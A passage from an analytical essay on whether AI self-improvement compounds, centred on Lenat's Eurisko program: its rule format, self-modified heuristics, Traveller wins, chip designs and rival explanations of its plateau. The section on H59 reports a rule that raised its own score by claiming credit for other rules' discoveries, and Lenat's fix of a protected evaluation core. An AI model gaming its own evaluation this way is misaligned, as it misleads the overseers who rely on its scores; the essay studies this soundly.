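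The search had therefore plateaued before reaching the best possible speed. The reason it later got past the plateau is less clear, because the successful run had a stronger model than the first run, a better starting point than the second, and 60 earlier rounds of work to build on. A fairer comparison would have let Gemini 2.5 Pro continue from its own best heuristic for just as long. The 0.61% gain is also modest, equal to about eight weeks of progress at the rate in Proebsting's law.

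Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improved compiler made the next search better, but the direct effect would be small. Even if a week-long search spent all its time running Clang, a Clang that was 0.61% faster would save only about an hour. The language model would still propose the same kinds of heuristic. The earlier search did help the later one by giving it a better heuristic to start from, but it did not improve the method of finding heuristics.

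Improving XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs, could contribute more directly to self-improvement, because it could speed up the models that do the searching. In one XLA task, Magellan's heuristics beat hand-written ones by 7% on an estimate of computing cost. In another, which splits a model's work across several chips, they roughly matched the leading entries in a programming contest, though the contest's organizers had not yet finished building the method into XLA. Chen and colleagues do not report measuring whether either result made a language model faster to train or run.

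## Case report: how Eurisko rewrote its own rules and what it achieved

Eurisko could write new rules, test them and use them to write more, which a compiler that compiles itself cannot do. Most of the evidence about how well this worked comes from Lenat, who built the program, ran it and decided each morning which of its new rules to keep.

### Units and slots

Eurisko stored everything it worked with as units, one for each concept, with a named slot for each property. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the science-fiction war game Traveller, had one slot for the categories the gun belonged to and another that pointed to data on its chances of hitting a target. Other slots recorded that Lenat had created the unit on 4 June 1981 by editing the one for nuclear missiles. Each unit linked to more general ones, so a fact Lenat entered once under "weapon" applied to every weapon.

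Eurisko scored how useful things had proved on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The energy gun had two scores. Its Worth, which rated it as a weapon, fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles in which ships with enough armor were immune to it. Its MyWorth, which rated it as a concept for Eurisko to work on, fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and gained little from it.

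Heuristics were also units. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1981) gives the example of a rule for creating looser versions of a predicate, or true-or-false test, that hardly ever comes out true. One slot held the rule's condition, that the test came out true less than 5% as often as an average test. Another held the resources the rule needed, including 10 seconds of computing time. Other slots held its record of good and bad results and its actions, such as lowering the test's Worth by 10% and adding a task to the program's list. AM, Eurisko's predecessor, had used a similar rule to loosen "these two sets are equal" into "these two sets are the same size", which led it to the idea of number.

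Eurisko stored rules as units, the same format it used for weapons and numbers, so any rule that could examine, alter or score a unit could do the same to another rule or to itself. Lenat therefore made no separate class for rules about rules. He recounts that Eurisko later defined such a class itself and kept it because, according to its records, running a rule on other rules usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts. Lenat estimated that testing a new rule took about ten times as much effort as testing a concept, because it can mean creating and testing a dozen new concepts. A generation of self-improvement was therefore slower than a generation of ship designs.

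The format took years to get right. In early versions, each heuristic had only two working slots, If and Then, and some of these held more than a page of code. When heuristics altered these large blocks, the results were terrible. Lenat, and later Eurisko itself, split the blocks into dozens of narrower slots. For example, many rules printed a message just before they finished, so Lenat created a slot for final messages. The average block shrank from 60 lines to 3, and a high percentage of alterations then produced valid rules. Each kind of slot was itself a unit, so Eurisko could also define new kinds. It added about one for every seven heuristics it found.

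### Topics, tasks and rules

Eurisko ran three nested loops. In the outer loop it picked a topic, such as number theory or games, and worked on it for minutes or, rarely, days. In the middle loop it picked a task within that topic, such as finding examples of prime numbers that read the same backwards. In the inner loop it picked heuristics that might help with the task and ran them for about a minute each. After every step the program recorded what happened, how long it took and whether it produced anything.

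Eurisko kept its tasks on an agenda, a list ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing each one. Those reasons could become outdated, so Eurisko recalculated the top task's rating before starting it. If the rating had dropped below that of the next task, the program moved the task down to its new place and checked the new top task in the same way. When a task failed, Eurisko usually put it back on the agenda, along with new tasks whose success might make it possible.

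To find suitable heuristics for a task, Eurisko started from the unit the task concerned and followed links up to more general units, collecting the rules attached to each. The number of candidates grew roughly with the logarithm of the total number of rules, so each new rule added little search time.

Each topic had its own agenda, because Lenat wanted Eurisko to stay with a topic after discoveries became less frequent. He thought research goes in bursts, and that someone who leaves a field as soon as it slows down will make only superficial discoveries. In one run, Eurisko gave Traveller an agenda separate from the one for other games. The Traveller agenda shrank as Eurisko ran out of things to try, and some days later the program merged it back into the agenda for games. The shrinking agenda shows that Eurisko reached a plateau in that one field.

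### Heuristic H12

The fullest example of Eurisko changing a rule and learning from the result involves a heuristic called H12. Like other heuristics, H12 had a quick check for whether it might be relevant to the current task and a slower check for whether it really was. Another heuristic was to generalize any operation with a long record of success. Eurisko had used H12 many times, so it added a task to generalize H12.

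When that task reached the top of the agenda, several heuristics supplied ways to carry it out. One of them made a copy of H12, called H12′, and changed the AND joining the conditions in its quick check to OR. H12′ needed only one of the conditions to hold, so it passed the quick check much more often. But it passed the slower check no more often than H12 did, so the extra passes were all false alarms, and the quick check didn't run noticeably faster.

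Eurisko deleted H12′ and then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

- Never replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalize the slot that holds a heuristic's quick check.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

A single failure doesn't justify an absolute ban, and most of these rules were probably too strict. So Eurisko gave each rule only some chance of taking effect and recorded in detail how well it worked. In the end, Eurisko kept the ban on replacing AND with OR and a variant of the ban on generalizing the quick check.

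Eurisko had improved the way it improved rules, which no compiler does by compiling itself. But the new rule only stopped it from wasting time on one kind of bad change, and didn't suggest any new kind of good one. Lenat expected most heuristics to be prohibitions like this, because they come from past failures, which are much more common than the successes that produce rules for suggesting moves.

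In his 1981 report, Lenat tells a similar story with different details. Eurisko dropped the second of two conditions joined by AND from a rule. The altered rule then fired far too often and kept creating new tasks and concepts, until another heuristic reacted to the pile of unexamined concepts and deleted it. Again Eurisko wrote preventive rules, and one of them, which protected AND, earned a high score. These may be separate incidents, or one that changed in the retelling.

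### A rerun with self-made rules

Lenat did once count what such rules were worth. He started from a heuristic that recommended creating narrower versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. The heuristic was itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied it to itself and produced 298 narrower versions. Lenat then restarted the program from the beginning, but kept the four self-made heuristics to which Eurisko had given its highest scores, and sorted the results of both runs:

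| | First run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower and potentially more useful | 2 | 2 |
| Looked narrower but did exactly the same | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often, with the same effect | 180 | 9 |
| Would practically never apply | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 298 | 39 |
| Tasks in the whole run | 500 | 75 |
| Computing time for the whole run | 34 minutes | 9 minutes |

The share of useful results, or hit rate, rose from 0.7% to 5.1%, and the run took about a quarter as long. One round of self-improvement made the next round much more efficient, which is the kind of effect Good's argument depends on. If every round had brought a similar gain, Eurisko would have improved very fast.

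The table also suggests why that was unlikely. Both runs found two useful rules, so the heuristics Eurisko wrote removed waste without adding to the yield. The rerun still produced 39 results, so removing all the remaining waste would raise the hit rate at most another twentyfold. The rerun also repeated the job Eurisko had learned the four heuristics from, much as the rustc team tuned its compiler on programs it also used as tests. A fairer trial would have used a new job. The four heuristics didn't screen out the harmful results, so Lenat wrote four more rules by hand to do that.

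### Traveller

Eurisko's best-known success came in a Traveller contest called Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet with an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. More than a hundred pages of rules determine, for example, how much thicker armor adds to a ship's weight and cost and how much it reduces the ship's agility. A ship has about 50 features with about 10 options each, and a fleet can include up to 100 different ships, so no computer could try every fleet. Most battles involve little tactical skill, and the better-designed fleet usually wins.

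Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He typed in 146 units describing its weapons, ships, kinds of damage and procedures, and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Most of the other entrants would bring similar fleets, and the game's designers had calculated that about twenty large ships was the best possible fleet.

Eurisko altered the fleet at random, discarded illegal versions, and then simulated battles, each taking between 2 and 30 minutes. It compared the winning fleet with the losing one and proposed several rules that would have favored the winner. If the winner had both more ships and thicker armor, for instance, either could explain the victory. Eurisko checked the rules against records of earlier battles. If more than one rule fit the records, it built fleets that followed one rule and violated the others, and had them fight. The rules that passed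 these tests restricted later alterations, so the search became less random.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that includes an interview with Lenat, puts the number of battles at about 10,000. By the summer of 1982, Eurisko had spent 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. Its fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, 75 of which were slow and heavily armored, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, an opponent with 20 ships would destroy about 15 of Eurisko's ships in the first exchange of fire and lose 5. After the next exchange Eurisko led by 70 ships to 11, and after two more it led by 46 to 1.

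Eurisko discovered one of its odder ships by accident. In a simulated battle, the only survivor on one side was a lifeboat that nothing could hit, round after round. Eurisko turned this into a rule to include one tiny, unarmed, very agile ship in every fleet. It then searched for a ship that could hit such a target, in case an opponent used one, and added that too. Neither ship fought until the final, where Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko was losing, it could leave the tiny ship in front, repair all the others behind it and start the battle again. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

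Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that such findings have little to do with real naval design, but his aim was to win the tournament. He also thought Eurisko's lack of common sense helped, because human designers tended to stick to what would work in real life.

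The organizers then closed the loopholes, for example by banning repairs during a battle. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final 1982 rules only about a week before the tournament, which would have been too little time for Eurisko to find a winning fleet the year before. The changes made many of Eurisko's best designs and design rules illegal or useless, but most of its more general rules still applied. One of these, the "nearly extreme" heuristic, recommended choosing a value close to the limit but not at it in almost every design decision. The 1981 fleet had followed this pattern, with 96 ships where the rules allowed 100 and an agility rating just above the minimum.

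In 1982 the heuristic quickly led to a ship with a massive attack and practically no defense. This ship made the opponent in the final resign without firing a shot, and Eurisko won again. Most of Eurisko's other ships were very fast and had no armor, the reverse of the year before. According to Johnson, the organizers said they would end the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won a third time, so Lenat withdrew it.

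The second victory is the best evidence that Eurisko's gains could accumulate. Eurisko had learned a heuristic in one contest and used it to save time in another with different rules. But Lenat doesn't report running the program on the 1982 rules without the old heuristics, so nobody knows how much time they saved. The "nearly extreme" heuristic is also about designing Traveller fleets, so it made Eurisko a better designer without necessarily making it better at finding heuristics.

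Lenat estimates that he deserves 60% of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40%, and he adds that neither could have won alone. He says he reviewed the results after every 12 hours of computing, which would mean he stepped in about a hundred times over 1,300 hours. He credits the program with all the innovative designs and design rules, and with recognizing the value of most of them. He recognized the value of the rest, and he sometimes caught faulty rules that Eurisko would have corrected only after wasting huge amounts of time.

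### Mathematics

For mathematics, Lenat gave Eurisko the set-theory concepts that AM had started with and 50 heuristics, which he and two colleagues had condensed from AM's 243. Eurisko discovered most of the number-theory concepts it later used. With about 200 concepts from set theory and number theory, it considered another thousand in about 500 hours. It rated 200 of them interesting, and people who examined them later agreed. These included 11 new heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot. Eurisko kept producing functions that looked new but did something trivial, such as returning their input unchanged, and three of the new slots held conditions for catching them.

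The program spent about half its time on elementary set theory, where it repeated many of AM's results, and a quarter on concepts that Lenat called awful. It spent the remaining quarter trying to create heuristics and slots. If that division held for all 500 hours, each new heuristic or slot took about seven hours of computing on average.

Eurisko added eleven rules to a stock of 50. One of the useful ones was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse, and Lenat thought the program would have run better with this rule from the beginning. But Eurisko found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, and Lenat gives no figures on whether it worked faster with the new rules. He also improved some of its finds himself. When Eurisko found a correct but slow method of factoring numbers, he replaced it with an efficient one.

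### Eurisko's own code

Eurisko was written in Lisp, so when Lenat gave it concepts about Lisp programming, it could work on its own code. He created units for 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of Eurisko's own functions. Two of the Lisp functions, EQ and EQUAL, compare objects. EQ tests whether two names refer to the same object in memory, which takes almost no time. EQUAL tests whether two objects have the same contents, which can mean going through them piece by piece.

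After trying the Lisp functions EQ and EQUAL on examples, Eurisko correctly conjectured that EQUAL is true whenever EQ is. It then used a heuristic to propose adding an EQ test at the start of EQUAL to make it faster. To Lenat's surprise, this worked, because the version of Lisp he was using, Interlisp-D, had a flaw that made EQUAL needlessly slow at comparing an object with itself. Programmers fixed the flaw immediately.

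Eurisko then substituted EQ and EQUAL for each other in its own code. Replacing EQUAL with EQ saves time but causes an error wherever two separate objects with the same contents should count as equal. Most of these replacements produced bugs, and most of the reverse replacements did nothing useful. Lenat reports "occasional improvements" without saying how many or how much time they saved. In another experiment, Eurisko overwrote data belonging to Lisp's basic symbols, which wrecked the system it was running on.

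Unlike a correct compiler's optimizations, Eurisko's changes were guesses. Guessing let it find improvements that nobody had listed in advance, such as the faster EQUAL, but most of the changes were wrong, and it had to test each one. It succeeded only with functions that Lenat had split into small slots, each labeled with the kind of code that belonged there.

Lenat had also described the three loops, which people had designed, as units so that Eurisko could redesign how it chose topics, tasks and rules. Its attempts "always resulted in bugs", and it never managed to improve the loops. Lenat blamed the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of how learning works. The description did let Eurisko find and correct a mistake it often made, which was to write heuristics whose quick check ran more slowly than the full one.

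### Chips and other fields

Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons used Eurisko to look for components for three-dimensional microchips. At first the program combined tiny regions of semiconductor material and electric fields. It soon reinvented several standard components, including a common type of transistor, because these had short descriptions in the vocabulary the researchers had given it. Gibbons, the chip expert, thought this level of detail was too fine, so they had Eurisko arrange paths for electric current instead. He committed to finding a way to build anything promising.

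Almost as soon as the researchers let heuristics guide the search, rules about symmetry led to a device that computes NAND and OR at the same time. NAND gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, and OR gives 0 only when both are 0. The device needs just seven regions of material, and the researchers adopted it as the basic building block of their designs. Eurisko also found a few useful design rules, such as running the wires north to south in one metal layer and east to west in the next. About one in every 500 plausible candidates was a useful device. The chip work took about ten times as much computing as designing the fleets.

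Another find came from an error that Eurisko had introduced itself. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes a heuristic that separated conditions joined by AND. The earlier conditions checked that a position lay on the design grid, and the last one checked its neighbors. Without the earlier checks, the program treated the left and right edges of the grid as touching. It then produced a remarkably small flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The design would work only if built on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half twist.

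In a simulation of biological evolution, Eurisko learned which changes tended to occur together in successful animals and began making them together. For example, an animal might have thicker fur, whiter fur and smaller ears than its parent. Lenat reports that the animals hardly improved when the changes were random but improved quickly when heuristics guided them. This comparison supports his claim that the learned rules mattered, but he gives no figures for it.

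Results in the remaining fields were more modest. Eurisko played Go poorly, though it adapted general strategies that a programmer who didn't know Go had drawn from chess and bridge. It also reorganized some of its own data. When chip designs began to have dozens or hundreds of parts, the program replaced the slot for parts with separate slots for gates, wires and other components. Lenat considered such changes among the most important Eurisko could make in the long run, but they were rare.

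### Rules that raised their own scores

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, about as high as the scale went. Lenat was excited, but he couldn't see what was so good about it. When he monitored it closely, he found that whenever a new conjecture had a high score, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko rewarded heuristics for their discoveries, so H59 kept gaining credit for work other rules had done.

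This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard Lenat put there. In the end he set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify, which included the code for judging whether its rules were any good.

H59 also shows that Eurisko's scores can't measure self-improvement. While H59's score was rising, a graph of the program's highest scores would have shown rapid progress. Lenat found the problem only because he looked at what the rule did.

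Another new heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that Eurisko had written. That included itself, and by luck it was among the first to be deleted. In 1981 Lenat reported that when Eurisko ran for very long periods, it would produce rules that triggered themselves in an endless loop, and much of his work at the time went into detecting these rules.

### How many rounds of improvement

Runaway self-improvement in Eurisko would have needed many generations of rules, each helping it write a better one. Lenat documents several single steps of this kind. The failure of H12′ led to rules that guided later changes, and the four self-made heuristics made the rerun more efficient. In a third case, the heuristic R26 often set off long computations. When applied to itself, it produced a version that ran only when there was plenty of computing time. The new version proved more useful, and Eurisko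 eventually retired the original.

A longer chain begins with a rule called R22, which looked for pairs of slots that could hold the same kind of thing and wrote heuristics that recommended studying cases where the two matched. It produced three heuristics from the unit for functions. The first was to give a function the same input twice, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Lenat points out that, applied to compiling, this heuristic suggests running a compiler on itself. The second was to look for a function's fixed points, and the third was to take an interest in functions whose inputs and outputs are of the same kind. All three led, or could have led, to good results elsewhere in mathematics or design. But Lenat had already written versions of all three for AM, so Eurisko had rediscovered rules that its author knew.

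None of these accounts describes three or more successive generations of heuristics, each better at producing heuristics than the one before. Such sequences may have existed, since Eurisko ran for thousands of hours. By 1981 it had written more than 300 heuristics about heuristics, while people had added 25 by hand. But only 2 of the 298 heuristics produced by the first run in the table were potentially useful, so a large total is weak evidence of progress.

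Lenat didn't publish Eurisko's rate of discovery over time either. For AM, he had reported that 125 of the first 200 new concepts were acceptable, but only 29 of the next 300. For Eurisko, he gives totals, such as 200 interesting concepts in 500 hours of mathematics. The same total could have come from a rate that rose, stayed level or fell to almost nothing after the first hundred hours. Without the rate, nobody can estimate the multiplier k. The program had the necessary data, because units had slots for their creation time and the person or heuristic that created them.

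Other people could check some of Lenat's claims. The tournaments had opponents and judges, a magazine for Traveller players printed the 1981 fleet in full, and an engineer can work out from the diagram whether the NAND and OR device does what he says. The failures he reports are also credible, since he had no obvious reason to invent them. His account is much weaker evidence of what usually happened, because he chose the examples from thousands of hours of running and calls the longest collection "anecdotal". The tournament victories confirm that the fleets were good, but not that Eurisko's new heuristics made them good. A program that made random changes and kept the winners might have found some of the same loopholes, and he doesn't report trying one on Traveller.

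It may now be possible to fill in some of the missing figures. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a web page about the discovery of the programs in a public archive after Lenat's death, reports that a user has run Eurisko on a revived version of Interlisp "with almost no changes". Someone could run it on mathematics for 500 hours and plot when each useful heuristic appeared. According to the page, it is less certain that the archive includes the Traveller material. Any new run would also lack Lenat's morning reviews unless someone else did them.

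## Testimony and re-examination: competing explanations of why Eurisko stopped

Lenat gave three explanations for the limits of his discovery programs. In 1979 he blamed AM's inability to find new heuristics. By 1983 he blamed the form in which he had written the heuristics, and in 1984 he blamed a shortage of common sense. Each time he built something to fix the problem, which gave the explanation a rough test. Other people have blamed rules that couldn't use their own results, a lack of insight, or small computers.

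### How AM ran down

AM, Lenat's doctoral project, defined mathematical concepts, collected examples of them and looked for patterns, but it did not prove theorems. According to Lenat's *AM article for AI Handbook* (1979), it started with 115 concepts and more than 200 heuristics, and in a couple of hours it defined about 300 new concepts, half of which mathematicians already knew well. Like Eurisko, it worked from an agenda of ranked tasks.

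Lenat tested how much the ranking of tasks mattered by making AM alternate between the top task and one chosen at random. This only halved its speed. The random tasks had apparently contributed almost nothing, but they hadn't diverted the program from productive work either.

After its early successes, AM drifted back to simple arithmetic. Eventually it printed a warning that no task on its agenda had a priority above 200. Lenat had found that about two dozen heuristics contributed to each interesting discovery, and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. Those figures imply roughly one discovery per heuristic, but they don't show that a program with a fixed stock of heuristics must run out of discoveries. They describe how far AM had got, and don't explain why a heuristic couldn't have contributed to a hundred discoveries. Lenat's attempts to help AM are better evidence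 that such a program runs out. When he added new heuristics by hand, AM made some more discoveries and then slowed down again.

In 1979, Lenat argued that AM, Eurisko's predecessor, levelled off because its stock of heuristics was fixed. But Eurisko could find new heuristics for itself and it levelled off too, so a fixed stock can't be the whole explanation.

### Representation

AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in Lisp. A test for whether two lists are equal, for example, can work like this:

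- If either list is empty, check that both are.
- Otherwise, check that the first items match, and then compare the rest of the lists in the same way.

If AM deletes the check on the first items, the program tests only whether the lists have the same length. This single deletion turns one useful concept into another, which is close to the idea of number.

Lenat came to think that AM had worked because it was written in Lisp. Lisp's designer, John McCarthy, had based the language on the foundations of mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical function often produced another function worth studying. This happened less often as the definitions grew from a few lines to half a page. As a made-up example, suppose a short definition allows 30 small changes, of which 6 give something interesting. If a definition ten times as long allows 300 changes but still only 6 interesting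 ones, the share of interesting changes falls from 20% to 2%.

AM's hit rate fell from about 63% for its first 200 concepts to 10% for the next 300. But AM may also have used up the easy mathematics. Lenat thought that every field has new ideas that are easy to find, and that mathematicians have had thousands of years to collect theirs. Definitions got longer as the easy ideas ran out, so we can't tell from the hit rate whether longer definitions or a shortage of easy ideas caused the fall.

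Heuristics were a much worse match for Lisp, and Lenat's remedy was to split them into slots. The concept "set of sets" is a small example of the difference. As a single block of code, its definition might check that the input is a set, then check each member in turn until none are left. A random change could make the program skip members or never stop. If the definition instead has one slot for the kind of container and another for what each entry must be, both contain "set". Putting "number" in the second slot gives sets of numbers, putting "list" in the first gives lists of sets, and putting "set of sets" in the second gives another level of nesting, all of which make sense. Eurisko's unit for one of its own slots used a similar pair, FilledWithA and EachEntryMustBeA.

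The code that goes through the members one by one still exists, but it is now part of the second slot's meaning. A programmer has to write it once, and after that a change to the concept can't damage it. So slots work partly by protecting knowledge that a programmer supplied.

When Lenat split heuristics up in the same way, most alterations to them began to make sense. This is the best evidence for the representation explanation, because he changed the format and the results changed with it. But meaningful rules are much easier to produce than useful ones. In the first of the two runs he compared, fewer than 1% of the new heuristics were potentially useful.

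A format that suits one field may suit the next one badly. When it did, Eurisko had to define new kinds of slot, which it did about once for every seven heuristics. Replacing one of the old 60-line blocks with 3-line ones takes about 20 slots. At that rate, if none of the old slots fitted a new field, Eurisko would have had to write about 140 heuristics before its vocabulary there was as good as the one it started with. But many slots do carry over, and in mathematics Eurisko found seven new kinds alongside only eleven heuristics, so the slots might have kept pace. The length of the code in Eurisko's newest heuristics would be a better guide than the ratio of slots to heuristics, because blocks growing back toward 60 lines would show that the format was failing again.

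Lenat still considered representation an unsolved problem in 1983. The blog post *Doug Lenat* (2023) quotes a passage from that year in which Lenat and Brown call finding a suitable representation as serious a bottleneck as getting knowledge into the program. They say they were then working on getting Eurisko to extend its own slots, so that its language would stay natural in new fields.

### The dispute over AM

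Other researchers couldn't check this account because Lenat hadn't published AM's code. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticized AI researchers for building impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas behind them, and used AM as their example. AM performed well, but its techniques were obscure, so nobody could build on it. Lenat had described many of its rules in loose English, and Ritchie and Hanna doubted that its control program could be as simple as he claimed.

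Lenat agreed with his critics about the standards of the field and accepted that he should have provided the code. He insisted that the control program was simple and that the complexity was in the rules. His thesis listed more than 240 rules, but he had combined some of them in the code, so the program had about 150, a few of them very large.

Lenat and Brown answered that Lenat had left out the code for phrases such as "not very often" because it was trivial. More damagingly, they also admitted that this code worked only because it suited elementary mathematics, so it contained a good deal of knowledge that wasn't on the list of heuristics. A cutoff for "rare" that works well for sets and numbers might be useless for warships. Some of AM's success therefore depended on choices that the program couldn't examine and that somebody would have to make again in each new field.

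Even AM's most famous discovery, prime numbers, has more than one explanation. Lenat shows how a heuristic about extremes leads to primes by picking out the numbers with the fewest divisors. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, credits a heuristic about overlaps. This heuristic defines the overlap between two concepts as a new concept when some but not most examples of one are also examples of the other, and AM had noticed that some but not most factorizations were pairs. Both routes are plausible, and AM may have had both heuristics, but anyone trying to work out which heuristics mattered most would need to know which one AM used.

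### Concepts that a program can't reuse

Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, rebuilt parts of AM and Eurisko in the 1980s from Lenat's descriptions. He agreed that small changes to a concept have to make sense in the language that describes it, but he thought a discovery program also needs what he called closure, the ability to build new concepts from the ones it has already produced.

Suppose a program starts with 100 concepts and can combine any two of them. It finishes after trying 10,000 combinations. If it can also combine the results, the next round has 10,100 × 10,100 combinations, or about 102 million.

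Haase's main example of a rule without closure is CANONIZE, which took AM from sets to numbers. CANONIZE works on two tests, one looser than the other, such as "same size" and "equal". It looks for a function f that turns the looser test into the stricter one:

same-size(x, y) is true exactly when equal(f(x), f(y)) is true

The function AM found replaces every item in a list with the letter T, so two lists of the same size become equal. For example, (cat, dog, hat) and (1, 2, 3) both become (T, T, T). Lenat named the lists of Ts "numbers", and AM then defined addition and multiplication for them.

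AM never used CANONIZE again. A mathematician might next treat two numbers as the same if they leave the same remainder when divided by 12, as in clock arithmetic, which again replaces a strict test with a looser one. But CANONIZE could recognize only a few simple ways of changing a list, such as reordering, adding or deleting items, and a row of Ts had no further structure for it to work on. AM also didn't represent 3 as the class of all lists with three items. Haase points out that Lenat supplied that connection when he chose the name.

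CANONIZE therefore led to one very important discovery and was then of no further use, much like an optimizer that has already been applied to itself. Haase argues that such rules contributed significantly to AM's failure. He doesn't identify a similar rule in Eurisko, whose heuristics could at least operate on other heuristics. Eurisko's cycle of self-improvement broke most clearly in its control code, where its attempts at improvement only caused bugs.

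Haase designed a new program, Cyrano, to have closure. Its version of CANONIZE produces actual classes, such as all lists with five items, which other rules can examine and combine. He expected it to find clock arithmetic and fractions, but it had not yet reached them when he wrote his paper. Closure lets a program continue, but it also multiplies the useless concepts the program could spend time on, so Cyrano needed a way to choose among them. One method he had tried was to test a new classification on a random sample and drop it if its classes overlapped so much that they hardly distinguished anything. He admitted that Cyrano was not advanced enough to show what would work.

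### Missing knowledge

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts and rules that people entered by hand. Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, in an online reference article on Eurisko, attribute the decision to the amount of preparation the program needed in every new field. Lenat had entered 146 units for Traveller alone. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat originally intended Cyc to supply Eurisko with knowledge.

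Lenat reasoned that 100 heuristics might lead to 1,000 discoveries, and that 100 heuristics about finding heuristics might lead to 1,000 heuristics and so to 10,000 discoveries. This tenfold gain is not a multiplier k of 10, because the chain has a beginning and an end. Unless the 1,000 new heuristics include better replacements for the original 100, the process stops when the originals wear out, which in Eurisko happened after a dozen or so uses. Lenat thought people avoid this because they can borrow ideas from anything else they know. A doctor, for instance, might think of surrounding an infection as an army surrounds its enemy.

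Some of Eurisko's results support him. Lenat reports that its few very general methods, such as generating candidates and testing them, hardly ever produced anything useful. Specific rules did better. Eurisko also gathered information about its users. If a new user pressed a certain key combination during startup, it inferred that the user was impatient and familiar with other computers. But it had very few facts about psychology, and it learned very little about users.

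A lack of knowledge explains the Traveller case less well. Eurisko had a detailed description of the game, and Lenat thought its lack of common sense was an advantage there, yet its Traveller agenda still ran down. Perhaps it had found nearly the best fleet the rules allowed, in which case more knowledge would not have helped much.

Robin Hanson defended Lenat's explanation in a 2008 blog post, *I Heart CYC*, after Yudkowsky had written that Lenat was wasting his life on CYC. Hanson wrote that Lenat had learned from Eurisko that the design of an AI program matters less than researchers think, and that programs learn slowly because they know so little. In this account, people should therefore enter knowledge by hand until a program knows enough to read and ask questions for itself. Hanson added that those who admire Eurisko most should take seriously the lesson its own author drew from it.

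Cyc's record since then has been disappointing. It grew to about 30 million facts and rules, which took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat predicted several times that it would soon learn mostly by itself, but it never did. Its commercial customers used it for much the same jobs as ordinary expert systems and database software.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a large enough store of hand-entered common sense will start to grow by itself. It is weaker evidence about Eurisko, which may have needed other things besides common sense. Cyc may also have stored its knowledge in an unsuitable form. The direct test would have been to compare Eurisko's results with and without Cyc's knowledge, but Lenat apparently never reported one. A defender of the theory can always reply that 30 million entries were too few, so the theory is hard to refute unless someone says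 in advance how many would be enough.

### Insight

Yudkowsky thinks Eurisko stopped because it lacked "insight", by which he means abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Eurisko made its changes at random or by following simple rules, and he didn't expect either method to get very far in such a large space of possibilities.

For example, ships that carried the energy gun lost mainly because of their opponents' armor. Eurisko instead picked out the gun's inability to hit anything at long range, and produced the rule that a ship shouldn't have many weapons with a range at which they can't hit at all. Lenat considered this a good rule, but Eurisko had found it by mistake, from a feature of the losing ships and without identifying why they lost.

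Missing insight or missing knowledge could explain why Eurisko stopped, but Yudkowsky defines insight as a kind of knowledge, so the disagreement is about how a program could get it. When commenters on his post asked what was wrong with Lenat's theory, Yudkowsky referred them to earlier essays, including *Artificial Addition*. It imagines people who don't understand arithmetic and try to build an adding machine by typing in facts such as "seven plus six equals thirteen". The machine needs a way to add, but to its builders it always seems to need more facts.

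That difference is testable in principle. An experimenter could double the number of facts in a program like Eurisko without changing how it writes rules, or improve how it writes rules without adding facts, then see which raises the rate of useful discoveries. But Lenat expected a threshold, so a small increase in facts might do nothing even if he was right. Eurisko's history fits Yudkowsky's view slightly better. The change to slots made its alterations far more sensible without adding facts about any field, and the four heuristics it made itself raised the hit rate in Lenat's rerun. However, those heuristics were also knowledge, which Eurisko had acquired from experience.

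Insight also needs a measure. Without one, saying that Eurisko stopped because it lacked insight is close to saying that it stopped because it couldn't find anything more. One possible measure is how many candidates a program must try for each useful one. The number was about 500 for Eurisko's chip designs, and an expert given the same components might need far fewer. If lowering this number moved a program's plateau while its knowledge and computing time stayed the same, the explanation would have a definite meaning.

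### Small computers and Lenat's part in the work

AM ran on very little memory. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame quotes Lenat's specifications for a computer with 256k of main memory, of which Lisp took up 140k. AM kept running out of room for its lists, so Lenat repeatedly changed how it stored its concepts.

A faster computer would have helped Eurisko more in some fields than in others. A computer 1,000 times as fast could have done Eurisko's 1,300 hours of work on Traveller in 78 minutes. But Eurisko ran out of promising tasks in Traveller, as AM did in its own work, and more speed would only have made them run out sooner. In chip design there were always more combinations to test, so with a faster computer Eurisko would have found more useful devices in a week, and it might then have learned more rules from them. Small computers may therefore explain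 slow progress in some fields, but they don't explain why the programs ran out of tasks in others.

Eurisko also depended on Lenat to remove its bad heuristics. Johnson reports that at first every unit listed Lenat as its creator, but that more and more units came to list heuristics instead, so Eurisko was producing a growing share of its own concepts. Lenat still decided which of them survived, and he could read only so many each morning. If his attention was the limit, useful discoveries should have depended more on the hours he spent reviewing than on the hours the computer ran. Running two copies of Eurisko, one with his morning reviews and one without, would have tested this.

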